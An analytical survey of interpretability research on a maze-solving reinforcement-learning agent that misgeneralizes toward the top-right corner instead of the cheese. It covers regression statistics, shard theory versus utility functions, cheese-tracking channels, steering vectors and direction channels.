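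The layout of the mazes suggests a simpler reading. The mazes have no loops, so the route from the cheese to the corner always passes through the decision square, and its length is the number of steps from the cheese to that square plus the number from there to the corner. The regression already includes the first distance, so the extra variable mostly adds information about the second. A positive coefficient would then mean that the mouse takes the cheese more often when the corner is farther from the decision square, as one would expect if the two destinations compete.

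Another of their regressions is consistent with this interpretation. When they also included the straight-line distance from the decision square to the 5 × 5 region, that distance had a coefficient of +1.239 and the coefficient for the cheese-to-corner route fell almost to zero. The two variables seem to contain much the same information. On its own, the distance to the corner may predict nothing because it is greatest in large mazes, where the cheese tends to be far away too. This is only a reinterpretation of published coefficients, and hand-edited mazes would test it better.

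### Why a discounting agent should only count steps

The contested finding was about the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese. It drew interest because an agent that discounts as in training would value the cheese by the number of steps needed to reach it, with cheese $s$ steps away worth $10 \times 0.999^{s}$ points.

The straight-line distance to the cheese doesn't affect its value in this calculation. Suppose the cheese is 20 steps from the decision square in two mazes. In one, the route goes 10 squares right and 10 up, so the cheese is about 14 squares away in a straight line. In the other, the route doubles back behind a wall and the cheese is only 2 squares away. The cheese is worth 9.80 points in both. If the corner was 40 steps away and the agent also valued it at 10 points, the corner would be worth 9.61 and the agent should choose the cheese in both mazes.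 If it valued the corner at 11 points, the corner would be worth 10.57 and the agent should choose the corner in both.

If an agent goes for the cheese behind the wall more often than the cheese at the end of the staircase, it must be responding to something other than path length, such as how close the cheese looks in the image. This would be relevant to cue capture because it would suggest that the sight of nearby cheese attracts the agent even when the path to it is no shorter.

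The same arithmetic shows that discounting is a poor explanation even for the effect of steps. Cheese 10 steps away is worth 9.90 points and cheese 60 steps away is worth 9.42, a difference of less than 5 percent. An agent with fixed values for the cheese and the corner should rarely switch from one to the other over such a small difference, unless the two values were already nearly equal. The network may just be worse at tracing long routes through the image.

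### The history of the straight-line finding

The idea that straight-line distance might matter came before the regressions. In *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results* (2023), Turner, writing as TurnTrout, invited readers to guess the team's findings before it published them. One question was whether the mouse would be more likely to take cheese that was closer to the decision square in a straight line, with the other distances held constant. One reader, who had talked to the team about its results, guessed that straight-line distance would matter and distance through the maze would not. They also thought the mouse might go to cheese within about 5 squares and ignore it beyond that. The team found a smooth effect, which does not fit such a cut-off.

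The team's first post, in March 2023, presented the influence of straight-line distance as one of its main results. Peli and Alex were much less sure in their follow-up. In their first batch of mazes, leaving this distance out reduced accuracy from 82.4 to 81.7 percent. In a second batch of 10,000 runs, leaving it out did not reduce accuracy. This surprised them, because their other qualitative results had held up in both batches. Hand-edited mazes were also inconclusive, because it is hard to change the straight-line distance without changing anything else, and the few edits they tried gave mixed results.

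They concluded that they had only weak evidence for the effect. In a footnote, they added that the main thing Turner would have changed about the first post was its presentation of the effect as a headline result.

The paper by Mini and colleagues, which appeared later that year, again makes a stronger claim in its main text. It presents straight-line distance as predictive even after controlling for the number of steps, and concludes that visual closeness "perceptually" activates the pursuit of cheese. The appendix is more cautious about straight-line distance than about the number of steps. It also reports that the conclusions held in a second dataset, but doesn't mention that dropping straight-line distance there had made no difference.

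In the appendix, Mini and colleagues report the three-variable regression for each of thirteen agents, with training regions from 3 × 3 to 15 × 15 and about 550 mazes per agent. The number of steps and the distance from the cheese to the corner had negative coefficients for all thirteen. The coefficient for the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese was negative for nine agents, zero for three and positive for one. Several of the negative values were tiny, and the largest in magnitude was for the 5 × 5 agent, which the team had chosen to study in detail.

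These coefficients are noisy because there are so few mazes per agent, but nine are negative and only one is positive, which suggests a real effect. If there is one, it is probably small and may differ between agents, and it is too uncertain to support much of an argument about what attracts the mouse. Peli and Alex suspected that the effect would show up more clearly in the action probabilities around the decision square than in counts of cheese reached. That seems right, because the counts also depend on everything that happens after the choice at the fork.

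### Several goals or one odd utility function

These statistics became part of a dispute about how to describe the agent. The team's work grew out of *shard theory*, which holds that reinforcement learning produces separate influences on behaviour, called shards, each active in situations like those where it earned reward. On this view, the maze agent has something like a cheese shard and a top-right shard. Their relative strength depends on the maze, and the mouse's route depends on which is stronger at the time.

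Alternatively, the agent can be described as picking whatever leads to the highest total value under a single *utility function*, which assigns a value to each outcome. A simple utility function would give the cheese one fixed value and the corner another, both discounted over time.

Peli and Alex argue that the effects of straight-line distance seem to rule out such a simple function. Their argument holds even without the contested finding, because the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner also has an effect, which is large and not in doubt. An agent with fixed values for the two destinations should compare the number of steps to each, and should not value the cheese less because it is far from the corner.

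A more complicated utility function might still work, and Peli and Alex offered one. In their model, the agent receives some value every turn, more of it the closer it is to the top right, plus a fixed bonus for being on the cheese square. It also discounts the future and doesn't know that reaching the cheese ends the episode. Going to cheese near the corner would then sacrifice little value, while going to cheese far from the corner would mean spending many turns in low-value squares. This would produce both of the well-supported effects. They doubted that such a model would match the data in detail but thought it deserved "a fair shot".

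A sufficiently complicated utility function can describe almost any behaviour after the fact, so shards and utility functions are better compared by which gives the shorter description and predicts better. Peli and Alex favour shards for two reasons, both tentative. They suspect that the agent's priorities may change as it moves through a single maze, which a stable utility function would not allow. Even if the priorities are stable, they think a utility function that fits would need a strange mixture of maze properties, which would be more naturally described by when different shards are active.

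Peli and Alex acknowledge that the decision-square statistics can't test the first of these suspicions, because they cover only one choice per maze. A test would have to compare the agent's preferences at several squares of the same maze. The 82.4 percent accuracy, which Mini and colleagues take as evidence for "context-dependent goals", does show that the choice depends on the maze and isn't just random. But it doesn't favour shards in particular, because the utility function that Peli and Alex propose would make the choice depend on the maze in the same way.

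Some newer evidence fits a utility function fairly well. The agents in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* had to choose between two coloured shapes in a maze, in combinations they had not met in training. The researchers gave each shape a single score for each agent and modelled the probability of choosing A over B as

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \sigma\big(\text{score}(A) - \text{score}(B)\big)$$

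where $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped function as in the logistic regressions above. They fitted the scores on three quarters of the pairs and predicted which shape the agent would choose more often in the remaining quarter. The predictions were right 89.73 percent of the time, against 50 percent for guessing. This means that the agents' preferences were largely consistent. An agent that preferred A to B and B to C would usually prefer A to C as well.

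Nothing in training required that consistency, so it is some evidence that the agents have a stable ranking of objects. But each comparison pools 100 mazes, so the scores average over near and distant objects. They can't show whether an agent's choice also depends on where the objects are, which is the main question about the cheese. Both descriptions could be partly right, since an agent could rank objects consistently on average and still be strongly influenced by their positions in any particular maze.

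### Would a more capable agent look different?

One commenter on Peli and Alex's post objected that we can't learn much about smarter agents from such a weak network. The commenter predicted that as agents improve, it becomes simpler and more accurate to describe them as choosing actions for their consequences, in this case finding the cheese. The regressions show patterns only because the agent misses the cheese fairly often. If it always found the cheese, there would be no differences in outcome for the distances to predict.

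A member of the team replied that the network was strong enough for its task. It reached the cheese in nearly every training episode, and so did a network with a quarter as many channels in each layer. Even the agent trained with a 15 × 15 region sometimes went to the corner, although a region of that size covers the whole of many mazes. The team member also doubted that a convolutional network could easily learn to search explicitly for the shortest path, so more training alone might not produce that behavior.

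The commenter then proposed a test with DreamerV3, a reinforcement learning algorithm that also learns a model of its environment. They offered to bet at even odds that a DreamerV3 agent trained on the same mazes would get the cheese more than 90 percent of the time in the test, and gave it about a one in five chance of exceeding 99 percent. The team member would have been "somewhat surprised" by the first result and "very surprised" by the second. The discussion ends without a result.

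The objection is a reasonable warning against generalising from one small network, but it is less convincing as a prediction about these mazes. The 5 × 5 agent can usually find its way to the cheese, so capability is not really the problem. An agent that went for the cheese everywhere would have earned no more reward in training than this one did. A better algorithm would still be trained on levels with the same gap. It might generalise differently, and the DreamerV3 experiment would be a good way to find out.

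The commenter also proposed keeping the number of possible cheese squares at 25 but scattering them over the whole maze. Despite their disagreement, the team member thought there was a good chance this would produce something closer to a general cheese-seeker. It would change the training levels but not the network's capability.

### Stopping short of the corner

Mini and colleagues note that in certain mazes the 5 × 5 agent reaches neither the cheese nor the corner. In one of their examples, it follows the route towards the top right but stops before the end. In another, it settles towards the bottom right.

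An agent without memory can easily get stuck like this, even at a spot that isn't its goal. If its most likely move is right on one square and left on the next, it will shuttle between the two. Mini and colleagues made the mouse in the second example continue to the far top right by changing the network's activations, so the layout of the maze was not what stopped it.

The paper doesn't report how often the mouse stops short, and its regressions record only whether the mouse reached the cheese. The 28.6 percent of mazes in which it didn't reach the cheese include trips to the corner, trips that ended partway there, and any runs in which the mouse turned towards the cheese but never arrived. That figure therefore shouldn't be read as the share of mazes in which the agent chose the corner.

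## How the maze network represents the cheese

The 5 × 5 agent misses the cheese in more than a quarter of the test mazes. Tests of the network's internals suggest that it represents where the cheese is even when it sends the mouse elsewhere.

### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

Mini and colleagues looked for representations of the cheese about halfway through the network, just after the eighth convolutional layer, where the 128 channels hold a total of 32,768 activations.

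The team found the relevant channels by eye, using a tool they had built to show how activations changed as someone moved the cheese around a maze. Peli Grietzer went through the channels that responded to cheese and noticed that channel 55 had positive activations at the cheese, usually around 0.6, and negative activations elsewhere, usually around −0.2. When the cheese moved left, the positive patch moved left too.

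Grietzer then set the whole channel to zero in dozens of mazes. The mouse became slightly but reliably less inclined to go to the cheese, and nothing else about its behaviour seemed to change.

Eleven of the 128 channels, the *cheese-tracking channels*, visibly followed the cheese in this way: 7, 8, 42, 44, 55, 77, 82, 88, 89, 99 and 113. The count isn't exact, because a channel could carry information about the cheese in a form that people wouldn't notice in a picture.

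Such channels are unsurprising, because cheese is a small yellow object and a filter that responds to yellow would behave much like channel 55. The more interesting question is whether the later layers use these channels to choose a move.

### How much of the maze one activation can reflect

A convolutional layer computes each number from a small neighbourhood in the layer before, so information spreads only a little way at each step. The network shrinks the grid twice before this point, from 64 × 64 to 16 × 16, which makes information spread faster. But nothing in this half of the network connects distant parts of the image directly. The fully connected layers, which can, come at the end.

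The team calculated that by this layer, a pixel in the top-left corner can affect only 25 of the 256 numbers in a channel, while a pixel in the middle can affect 100.

Each of those numbers corresponds to a block of 4 × 4 pixels, about one and a half maze squares across. A single activation can therefore reflect what is within roughly eight squares of its position in the maze. This range covers all of a small maze but only part of a 25 × 25 one.

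This limits what the layer can represent. To work out that the cheese is 40 steps away down the left-hand branch, the network has to combine information about walls from all over the maze, and no single activation at this depth can do that in a large maze. But marking where the cheese is requires only the pixels around it. We should therefore expect to find markers of location in this layer, and the network must trace long routes mostly in later layers.

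### Cheese that the mouse passes by

*Exploring Shard-like Behavior*, a follow-up from September 2024, tested whether the same network still represents the cheese when the cheese doesn't affect the network's moves. The experiments used a maze with no inner walls. Placing cheese in a corner or near the centre changed the mouse's preferred moves in the squares around the cheese but left them much the same farther away.

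The study then trained *probes*, simple classifiers that predict a fact from a network's activations, to detect whether the maze contained cheese. The training data covered every combination of mouse and cheese positions, and half the examples had no cheese. The probes were perfectly accurate at most layers, even though the data included many positions where the cheese had almost no effect on the mouse's moves. At the network's final action scores, accuracy was still about 90 percent.

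A successful probe is weak evidence on its own, because the cheese is visible in the input image and a probe could detect it directly from the image. The number of activations the probe needs is more informative. After the first residual block (a group of two convolutional layers), the probe needed more than 100 activations to detect cheese accurately. After the next block, it needed more than 50, and at the layer with the cheese-tracking channels, it needed only one.

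That last result probably depends on maze size. The coordinates in the experiment run from 0 to 14, and in a 15 × 15 maze an activation near the centre is within reach of cheese on any square. In a 25 × 25 maze, no single activation at this layer could be within reach of every square.

The study also compared each layer's activations with and without cheese in the bottom-left corner, placing the mouse at increasing distances from the cheese along the diagonal towards the top right. In the early and middle layers, the difference that the cheese made hardly depended on the mouse's position. It began to depend on position in the last third of the convolutional layers, and did so most strongly in the fully connected layer that follows them. In that layer, the difference was largest when the mouse was next to the cheese and had mostly faded by about four squares along the diagonal.

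The middle of the network represents the cheese wherever the mouse is, and the later layers respond to it much more when the mouse is close. The four-square range may not hold in ordinary mazes. The agent was never trained on mazes without walls, and in ordinary test mazes the cheese's influence on the agent declines smoothly with distance.

### Swapping in activations from another maze

To find out whether the cheese-tracking channels affect the mouse's moves, Mini and colleagues used *resampling*, which replaces some activations with those from another maze. Their hypothesis was that the eleven channels influence behaviour only by carrying the position of the cheese in the image. If so, it shouldn't matter which maze the activations come from, provided the cheese is in the same place. The test goes as follows:

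- Run the network on maze A and record its action probabilities.
- Run it on maze B, which has different walls, and store the activations of the eleven channels.
- Run it on maze A again, but overwrite the eleven channels with the stored values and let the remaining layers finish the computation.
- Compare the new action probabilities with the original ones.

The researchers did this in 200 mazes and checked whether the most likely move at the decision square changed. It changed in 40 percent of cases when the cheese in maze B was in a different place, and in 11 percent when it was in the same place.

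We should expect the first figure to be well below 100 percent, because the new cheese position will often lie down the same branch as the old one, and in some mazes the mouse was heading for the corner anyway. The paper doesn't report how often moving the real cheese changes the mouse's move, which would be the natural comparison. The 11 percent is a more direct problem for the hypothesis, since it should be close to zero if the channels carried only the position of the cheese.

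A second measurement gave weaker results. In 30 mazes, the researchers calculated the average change in action probabilities across all open squares, and repeated the test with eleven other randomly chosen channels.

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

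As expected, the cheese's position changes the effect of replacing the cheese-tracking channels but not the effect of replacing random ones. However, replacing the cheese-tracking channels has a larger effect than replacing random ones even when the cheese is in the same place, which the hypothesis doesn't predict.

Mini and colleagues suggest that the channels they selected may influence moves unusually strongly in general. In a small check that supports this, replacing channel 55 alone changed the move probabilities by 0.18 percent with the cheese in the same place and 0.31 percent with it elsewhere. For channel 52, which they picked at random, both figures were 0.06 percent. The cheese-tracking channels may also carry some information about walls near the cheese, which are well within their receptive field at this depth.

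The averages are small partly because most squares in a maze are corridors, where the mouse has only one sensible way to go. If a maze has 100 open squares and the swap completely reverses the choice at one fork, the average change is only 1 percent, even though the mouse ends up somewhere else. The researchers similarly note that their statistic can't distinguish many tiny changes from a few important ones. The result at the decision square is therefore a better guide to what the channels do.

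The location of the substitute cheese also mattered. The mouse tended to go to that location when the stored activations came from a maze with cheese near the top right, but it usually went to the top-right corner when they came from a maze with cheese in the bottom right. Real cheese far from the corner is also less attractive to this agent, so the later layers seem to process the substituted position much like a real one.

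### Redirecting the mouse with one activation

Resampling replaces 2,816 activations at once, but Mini and colleagues also tried changing just one. They picked a spot in the maze and set the activation at the matching position in channel 55 to +5.5, about nine times the channel's usual value at the cheese. The mouse often went to the chosen spot and ignored the real cheese.

The team tried various values on one maze before settling on 5.5. The edit doesn't always work, though it is fairly reliable for targets towards the upper right and less so elsewhere. For the largest mazes, one team member roughly guessed, without running the numbers, that editing about eleven activations would work about half the time for the top-left corner and 14 percent of the time for the bottom right.

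The negative numbers in channel 55 seem to matter little. When the team set the whole channel to −0.2 except for a high value at the target, the edit worked about as well as before, though the real cheese became slightly less attractive. One reason may be that the next block starts by setting negative numbers to zero, although they can still reach later layers by a path that skips this step.

To measure the edits, the researchers used the *normalized path probability*. If the direct path from the start to a square has $t$ steps, and $\pi(a_i \mid s_i)$ is the probability that the agent makes the correct move $a_i$ at square $s_i$, then

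$$P_{\text{path}} = \sqrt[t]{\prod_{i=0}^{t-1} \pi(a_i \mid s_i)}$$

The normalized path probability is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves along the path. If a target is three steps away and the correct moves have probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the chance of walking straight there is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36, and the normalized path probability is the cube root of that, about 0.71. Taking the root keeps long paths from scoring low just because they have more steps.

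Editing channel 55 alone gave an average of 0.647 over all possible targets in 13 × 13 mazes without cheese. Editing all eleven channels, with a smaller value of +1.0 added to each, raised the average to 0.695.

These figures don't mean that the mouse reaches its target 65 or 70 percent of the time. If nine moves on a 10-step path are certain and the mouse takes the correct branch at the one fork only 1 percent of the time, it almost never arrives, but the score is still $0.01^{1/10}$, or about 0.63. The measure is useful for comparing edits, but a modest difference in score can correspond to a large difference in how often the mouse arrives.

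Editing raised the average score for targets at every distance from the route to the top-right corner, but scores were lower for targets farther from that route. Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than any edit, so Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has other cheese-related circuits outside the eleven channels.

They are probably right, but the comparison doesn't prove it. One large number in a channel only crudely imitates the pattern that real cheese produces, which may explain some of the gap. A cleaner test would be to set all eleven channels to the values they take when cheese is on the target square, then compare the result with moving the cheese.

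### Subtracting the cheese

The team's earliest successful edit didn't involve picking out channels. They ran the network on a maze with cheese and on the same maze without it, and took the difference between the activations at this layer. This is the *cheese vector*, an example of a steering vector. Write $A(m, c, x)$ for the activations in maze $m$ with cheese at $c$ and the mouse at $x$, and $x_0$ for the starting square. The cheese vector is

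$$v(m, c) = A(m, c, x_0) - A(m, \varnothing, x_0)$$

where $\varnothing$ means no cheese. As the mouse moves through the maze, the researchers replace the activations at every step with

$$A'(m, c, x) = A(m, c, x) + \alpha\, v(m, c)$$

Setting $\alpha = -1$ subtracts the cheese vector, and $\alpha = +1$ adds it.

Across 100 mazes, subtraction lowered the median probability of moving towards the cheese at the decision square from 0.81 to 0.03, and the mouse mostly went towards the top right instead. Adding random numbers of similar size made the mouse's movements incoherent, so the effect of subtraction wasn't just damage to the network.

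When the mouse is on its starting square, subtracting the vector gives exactly $A(m, \varnothing, x_0)$, the activations for the maze without cheese. The team computed the vector with the mouse at the start, so this result isn't guaranteed on other squares. The subtraction still works there, presumably because the cheese mostly affects activations near itself, and its effect at this layer is much the same wherever the mouse stands.

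If that is right, subtracting the vector should be nearly the same as removing the cheese from the image. The two produced almost identical behaviour in several mazes, but not in a few others, including a 5 × 5 maze. In a maze that small, the mouse and the cheese are always close enough to affect the same activations, so the cheese's contribution may change as the mouse moves.

Adding the vector did almost nothing. The team first thought the vector might represent a general motivation to get cheese, in which case adding it should have made the mouse pursue the cheese more. Grietzer proposed instead that it affects whether the network detects cheese at a particular place. If the network already detects the cheese, strengthening that signal would change little.

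Tests in other mazes support this. A cheese vector from one maze also worked in a maze with different walls and colours, but only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. Moving the cheese two squares shifts its pattern by about one place in the 16 × 16 grid, so the old and new patterns still largely overlap. If the cheese is farther away, subtracting the vector removes a signal from a place where there is no cheese, and the real cheese still influences the agent.

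### Belief or motivation?

Mini and colleagues describe these circuits as part of the agent's motivation, and write about steering it through an "internal motivational API". A reader of the team's first post asked why channel 55 should be called a motivation, since moving the cheese would most obviously change the agent's belief about where the cheese is.

It can be hard to tell from behaviour whether an intervention has changed the network's goal or only its representation of where the cheese is. If someone moves the pin for a bakery on your map, you'll walk to the wrong street, but you'll want bread as much as before. Setting an activation in channel 55 to +5.5 could similarly change where the network represents the cheese without changing its goal.

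The first of the team's two replies was that the channels don't all do the same thing. Editing channel 88 has much the same effect as editing channel 55, but channel 42 seems to influence the mouse only in certain parts of the maze. Each channel might therefore feed a slightly different computation that favours going to the cheese under slightly different conditions.

The team also replied that by "cheese-seeking motivation" they meant whatever part of the network's computation draws the mouse towards a location that normally matches the cheese's. A motivation in this sense has to consist of simpler steps that aren't motivations, and one of these steps is marking where the cheese is. The reader accepted that motivations must reduce to simpler parts, but doubted that editing beliefs would reliably control a much more capable agent with complicated plans. The team agreed and said that this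 was not their main aim.

A similar ambiguity came up before the results were out. Turner had asked readers to predict whether the team would find an activation that represented where the agent was "trying" to go and could be changed to redirect it. One reader gave a 99 percent chance if detecting the cheese in an early layer counted, and 15 percent if the activation had to be among the inputs to the final fully connected layers.

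The evidence suggests that these channels are better described as a "belief", at least if that means only a record of location that affects behaviour. A stronger cheese signal doesn't make the mouse more drawn to the cheese, and the cheese vector stops working when the cheese is somewhere else. If the channels also determined how attractive the cheese is, the mouse should head for the corner less often when a position near the bottom right is substituted. The network seems to determine that attraction later, perhaps in the channels for particular directions of movement that *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy* describes.

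The team's first reply still has some support. Channel 42 doesn't behave like a plain record of location, and replacing the cheese-tracking channels has some effect even when the cheese stays put. "Belief" may also suggest too much. People can use a belief about where something is for many purposes, including avoiding it, whereas the experiments show this network using the location only to approach. A further experiment could test whether the edit to channel 55 also changes the critic's estimate of future reward. If it does, the network uses the same record for at least two purposes.

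### Other networks do it differently

*How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target?* follows up the work on cheese channels with an agent that has several kinds of object to collect. It found no channels specialised for particular objects, so the arrangement in the maze network is not universal. In the multi-goal agent, strongly negative regions within a channel marked places of interest, and these regions became much more positive as the agent collected the objects there. Adding the same number to an entire channel could redirect the agent completely.

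Some networks also represent more than an object's location. Taufeeque et al. (2026), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, studied a network with memory that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle game. The network's channels hold the planned path, and its filters extend the path step by step. When a path runs into an obstacle, negative values spread backwards along it and erase the last few steps, so another path can replace it. Nobody has shown anything like this in the maze network's cheese-tracking channels, which mark a location but not a route to it.

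A goal's location can be found in a network's activations even when changing it in one layer doesn't redirect the agent. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports a test on the language model GPT-OSS-20B, acting as an agent on a grid. The researchers replaced activations in one layer at a time with those from a run in which the goal or the agent was somewhere else. They chose cases where the two runs had different correct moves and the model got both right. None of the 456 replacements changed the model's move. In the maze network, by contrast, changing one activation out of 32,768 often sends the mouse somewhere else.

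## How the maze network represents the corner and chooses a move

Eleven channels in the middle of the maze network represent where the cheese is, yet the 5 × 5 agent often heads for the top-right corner. One possible reason is that the network also represents the corner, and the two signals compete. Or it may not represent the corner at all, and may favour moves that lead up and to the right unless the cheese signal is strong enough to change them. Both would produce much the same routes, so telling them apart requires evidence from inside the network.

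### The top-right vector

Peli Grietzer had noticed that the mouse was more inclined to go to the top right when the open squares of the maze reached closer to the top-right corner of the whole game grid. Turner used this observation to build a second steering vector. Starting from a maze $m$, Turner made an edited copy $m'$ with an extra corridor up to the corner of the grid, and left the cheese at $c$ and the mouse on its starting square $x_0$. In the notation used for the cheese vector, the *top-right vector* is

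$$v_{\text{TR}}(m) = A(m', c, x_0) - A(m, c, x_0)$$

The activations come from the same layer as the cheese vector. (The main text of the paper by Mini and colleagues prints the two mazes in the opposite order and leaves the cheese out of the edited one. The order here is the one in Turner's account and in the paper's appendix, and it is the one that makes sense of the results.)

Mini and colleagues tested the vector at the decision squares of 100 mazes. Adding it made the mouse more likely to take the branch towards the corner. In some mazes where the mouse normally stops short of the corner, it went all the way with the vector added. Turner had looked for a second vector in January 2023 and failed, and gave this idea a 30 percent chance of working at the first attempt. It did, so the result isn't just the best of many tries.

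The effect was usually weaker in small mazes, and Turner didn't know why. In Turner's main example maze, adding half the vector had a minor effect and adding all of it had a strong one. Larger multiples often had little additional effect, until the behaviour broke down. At 20 times the vector, the mouse became much more likely to go down or left, the opposite of the vector's normal effect.

When the team both added the top-right vector and subtracted the cheese vector, the mouse ignored the cheese and went to the corner. They were surprised that the two edits didn't interfere, though they illustrate this with only one maze and say that it "sometimes" holds.

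### Why subtracting the vector does not repel the mouse

In the same 100 mazes, subtracting the vector did not lower the probability of going to the corner, which is surprising if adding it makes the corner more attractive. Turner called this a "head-scratcher" and compared it to the finding that adding the cheese vector did not increase cheese-seeking.

The way the team built the vectors may account for part of this, since both edits work in the direction that produces the activations of a real maze. On the starting square, adding the top-right vector gives exactly $A(m', c, x_0)$, so the later layers compute what they would if the extra corridor were there. Subtracting it gives $2A(m, c, x_0) - A(m', c, x_0)$, which need not correspond to any maze. For the cheese vector, subtracting gives the activations of the maze without cheese, while adding doesn't give those of a real maze.

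This can't be the whole explanation, because adding five times the top-right vector doesn't correspond to a real maze either, and it still draws the mouse to the corner. But there was no strong reason to expect the reverse edit to produce the reverse behaviour. A fairer test would be to block the top of the maze, so that the highest reachable square is lower, and then add the resulting difference in activations.

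A reader of Turner's post proposed that the vector changes what the network perceives without changing its values. Suppose the mouse values each square by adding how far right and how far up it is, plus 10 if the cheese is there. If the best corner it can reach is 18 squares right and 18 up, that corner is worth 36. Cheese that is 16 squares right and 12 up is worth 38, so the mouse goes to the cheese. If the vector makes the network register a path to a corner 24 squares right and 24 up, that corner is worth 48, and the mouse goes there instead. Subtracting the vector should change nothing, because it would remove a path that the network hadn't detected anyway.

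The reader admitted that this formula was probably far too simple, but the general idea fits the asymmetry better than the paper's explanation does. Mini and colleagues suggest that the network tracks the "priority" of going to the top right, and that adding the vector raises it. But the unedited mouse already goes to the corner in many mazes, so subtracting the vector should have lowered that priority.

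Another experiment could add the vector in very small increments, both positive and negative, to find which of the next few layers makes the responses asymmetrical. The asymmetry might start at the operation right after the edit, which sets negative numbers to zero.

### No known corner channel

The vector from one maze often works in another. In one large maze, a vector from a different large maze drew the mouse to the corner. In a second large maze, the mouse tended to go up and then right but didn't quite reach the corner. When Turner used a vector from a very small maze in a large one, the mouse navigated competently to the middle.

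That last result suggests that the vector encodes a location in the image. A small maze is padded, so its top-right corner lies nearer the middle of the image, and marking that position in a large maze would draw the mouse there. The "up and then right" result looks more like a general push in those two directions. Each result comes from a single pair of mazes, so we can't tell from them which description is better.

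The top-right vector contains 32,768 numbers and comes from two images with different walls, so it must include information about the extra corridor as well as anything that concerns the corner. It shows that the network responds to how far the open squares extend towards the top right. The network could do this without storing the corner as a target, so the vector should not be treated as the corner's equivalent of channel 55.

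No one who has studied the network has reported a channel that tracks the corner. Such a channel would be harder to find than the cheese-tracking ones, because moving the corner requires changing the walls, which also changes many other activations.

Turner reports the top-right vector only for the 5 × 5 agent, so we don't know how the agent trained with cheese on one square represents the corner. Turner did try the cheese vector on the other fourteen agents, after predicting with 80 percent confidence that it would visibly work on at least seven. It worked on all except the one-square agent, which never went out of its way for the cheese, so there was no cheese-seeking to remove. The 2 × 2 agent was borderline because it rarely moved towards the cheese. In the 6 × 6 agent, adding the cheese vector increased cheese-seeking in one maze, so the asymmetry between adding and subtracting the vector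 isn't the same for every agent.

### Channels that point up and right

For a 2023 capstone project at ARENA, a training programme for AI safety researchers, one researcher started from the other end of the same network. They made two mazes that differed by a single wall, so that the mouse had to go up to reach the cheese in one and right in the other. They then looked for channels in the last convolutional layer whose activations differed greatly between the two mazes.

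The activations in channel 121 summed to 36.7 in one maze and 1.9 in the other. After testing rotated copies and then random mazes, the researcher concluded that a high sum means "go up". Channel 73 does the same for "go right". The high values appear only around the mouse's position, so these channels represent its next move rather than a distant target.

In 25 × 25 mazes with the cheese in the training region, a sum above 30 in channel 121 meant that the route to the cheese almost certainly led up. With the cheese elsewhere, it no longer did. The researcher then took mazes where the mouse was on the decision square and the channel was above 30, and compared the cheese's direction with the mouse's most likely move. For channel 73, out of every 100 such mazes:

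| Position of the cheese | Right leads to the cheese, mouse goes right | Right leads to the corner, mouse goes right | Right leads to the corner, mouse goes another way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the training region | 98 | 0 | 2 |
| Outside the training region | 33 | 65 | 2 |

When channel 73 is high, the mouse goes right 98 percent of the time in both rows, so the last layers of the network seem to use the signal in the same way whether or not the mouse is heading for the cheese. The difference is in where the signal points. When the cheese is in its usual region, channel 73 points to it even where the corner lies down the other branch, so it can't just be a signal for the corner. When the cheese is elsewhere, channel 73 points to the corner about twice as often as to the cheese.

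Channel 121 behaved much the same. With the cheese outside the training region, the mouse still went up about 95 percent of the time when the channel's activation was high, but going up usually took it away from the cheese. The farther the cheese was from the top right, the less often the channel's activation matched the direction of the cheese, as expected from the behavioural statistics.

The rows aren't perfectly comparable, because the decision square tends to be closer to the cheese and the corner in training mazes than in the others. The researcher didn't control for this, so some of the change may come from distance to the fork rather than the cheese's position. The table also covers only cases where channel 73 was already high, so it doesn't show how often the channel stays low when the mouse should go right.

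### Removing the "go up" signal

To check that channel 121 affects the mouse's moves, the researcher set the whole channel to zero and let the agent play 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner. The mazes were 15 × 15 because the agent almost never reaches cheese in that corner in 25 × 25 mazes.

| | Original agent reached the cheese | Original agent did not |
|---|---|---|
| Agent without channel 121 reached the cheese | 36.6% | 15.7% |
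| Agent without channel 121 did not | 3.5% | 42.2% |

The success rate rose from about 40 to 52 percent. (The four published figures add up to 98 instead of 100, so one of them is probably slightly off.) The edit made the agent reach cheese it had previously missed in more than four times as many mazes as it made the agent miss cheese it had previously reached, which is far too large a difference to be chance.

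The researcher deliberately chose mazes where removing channel 121 was likely to help. The mouse starts at the bottom left and the cheese is at the bottom right, so the mouse seldom has to go up, and a strong "go up" signal mostly does harm. If the cheese were near the top, removing the channel would presumably make the agent do worse. The experiment therefore shows that channel 121 makes the mouse go up, but it doesn't offer a way to repair the agent. The researcher didn't report the effect of setting an unrelated channel to zero, which would have been a useful control.

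Channels other than 121 also signal direction. The researcher listed eight besides 121 and 73 that seemed to stand for one or two directions, such as "left" or "down or left", but checked only 121 and 73 on random mazes. Removing sixteen important channels at once changed many of the mouse's moves in one of the original test mazes, but the mouse would still have gone to the cheese, so the direction information must be spread over many channels.

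The network may also have clear direction channels partly because of how the game builds its mazes. Every square with two odd coordinates is a wall and every square with two even coordinates is open, so a mouse between two junctions can move only vertically or only horizontally. The researcher wondered whether a network trained on less regular mazes would have such a clear "go up" channel.

### How the cheese and the corner may share a signal

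These results suggest that some parts of the network favor the move that leads to the cheese, while others favor the move that leads to the corner. Both seem to feed the same direction channels, and the last layers seem to add up their contributions and select the direction with the highest total. At a fork, the agent usually goes toward the cheese if it is in the training region, but goes toward the corner more often as the cheese is placed farther from that region.

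If this picture is right, the competition is mostly settled by the last convolutional layer, since the mouse nearly always goes where a strong direction channel points. It takes place between the middle of the network, where the cheese-tracking channels are, and that last layer. Nobody has traced it through those layers. One could subtract the cheese vector in the middle of the network and measure how channels 73 and 121 change, then do the same with the top-right vector. If both edits work by changing the same direction channels, that would directly support the picture.

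The experiments also leave open what in the network drives the agent toward the corner. The network might represent the corner as a place, or it might have many habits, such as favouring the upper branch at a certain kind of junction, that together lead there. The direction channels would look the same in both cases.

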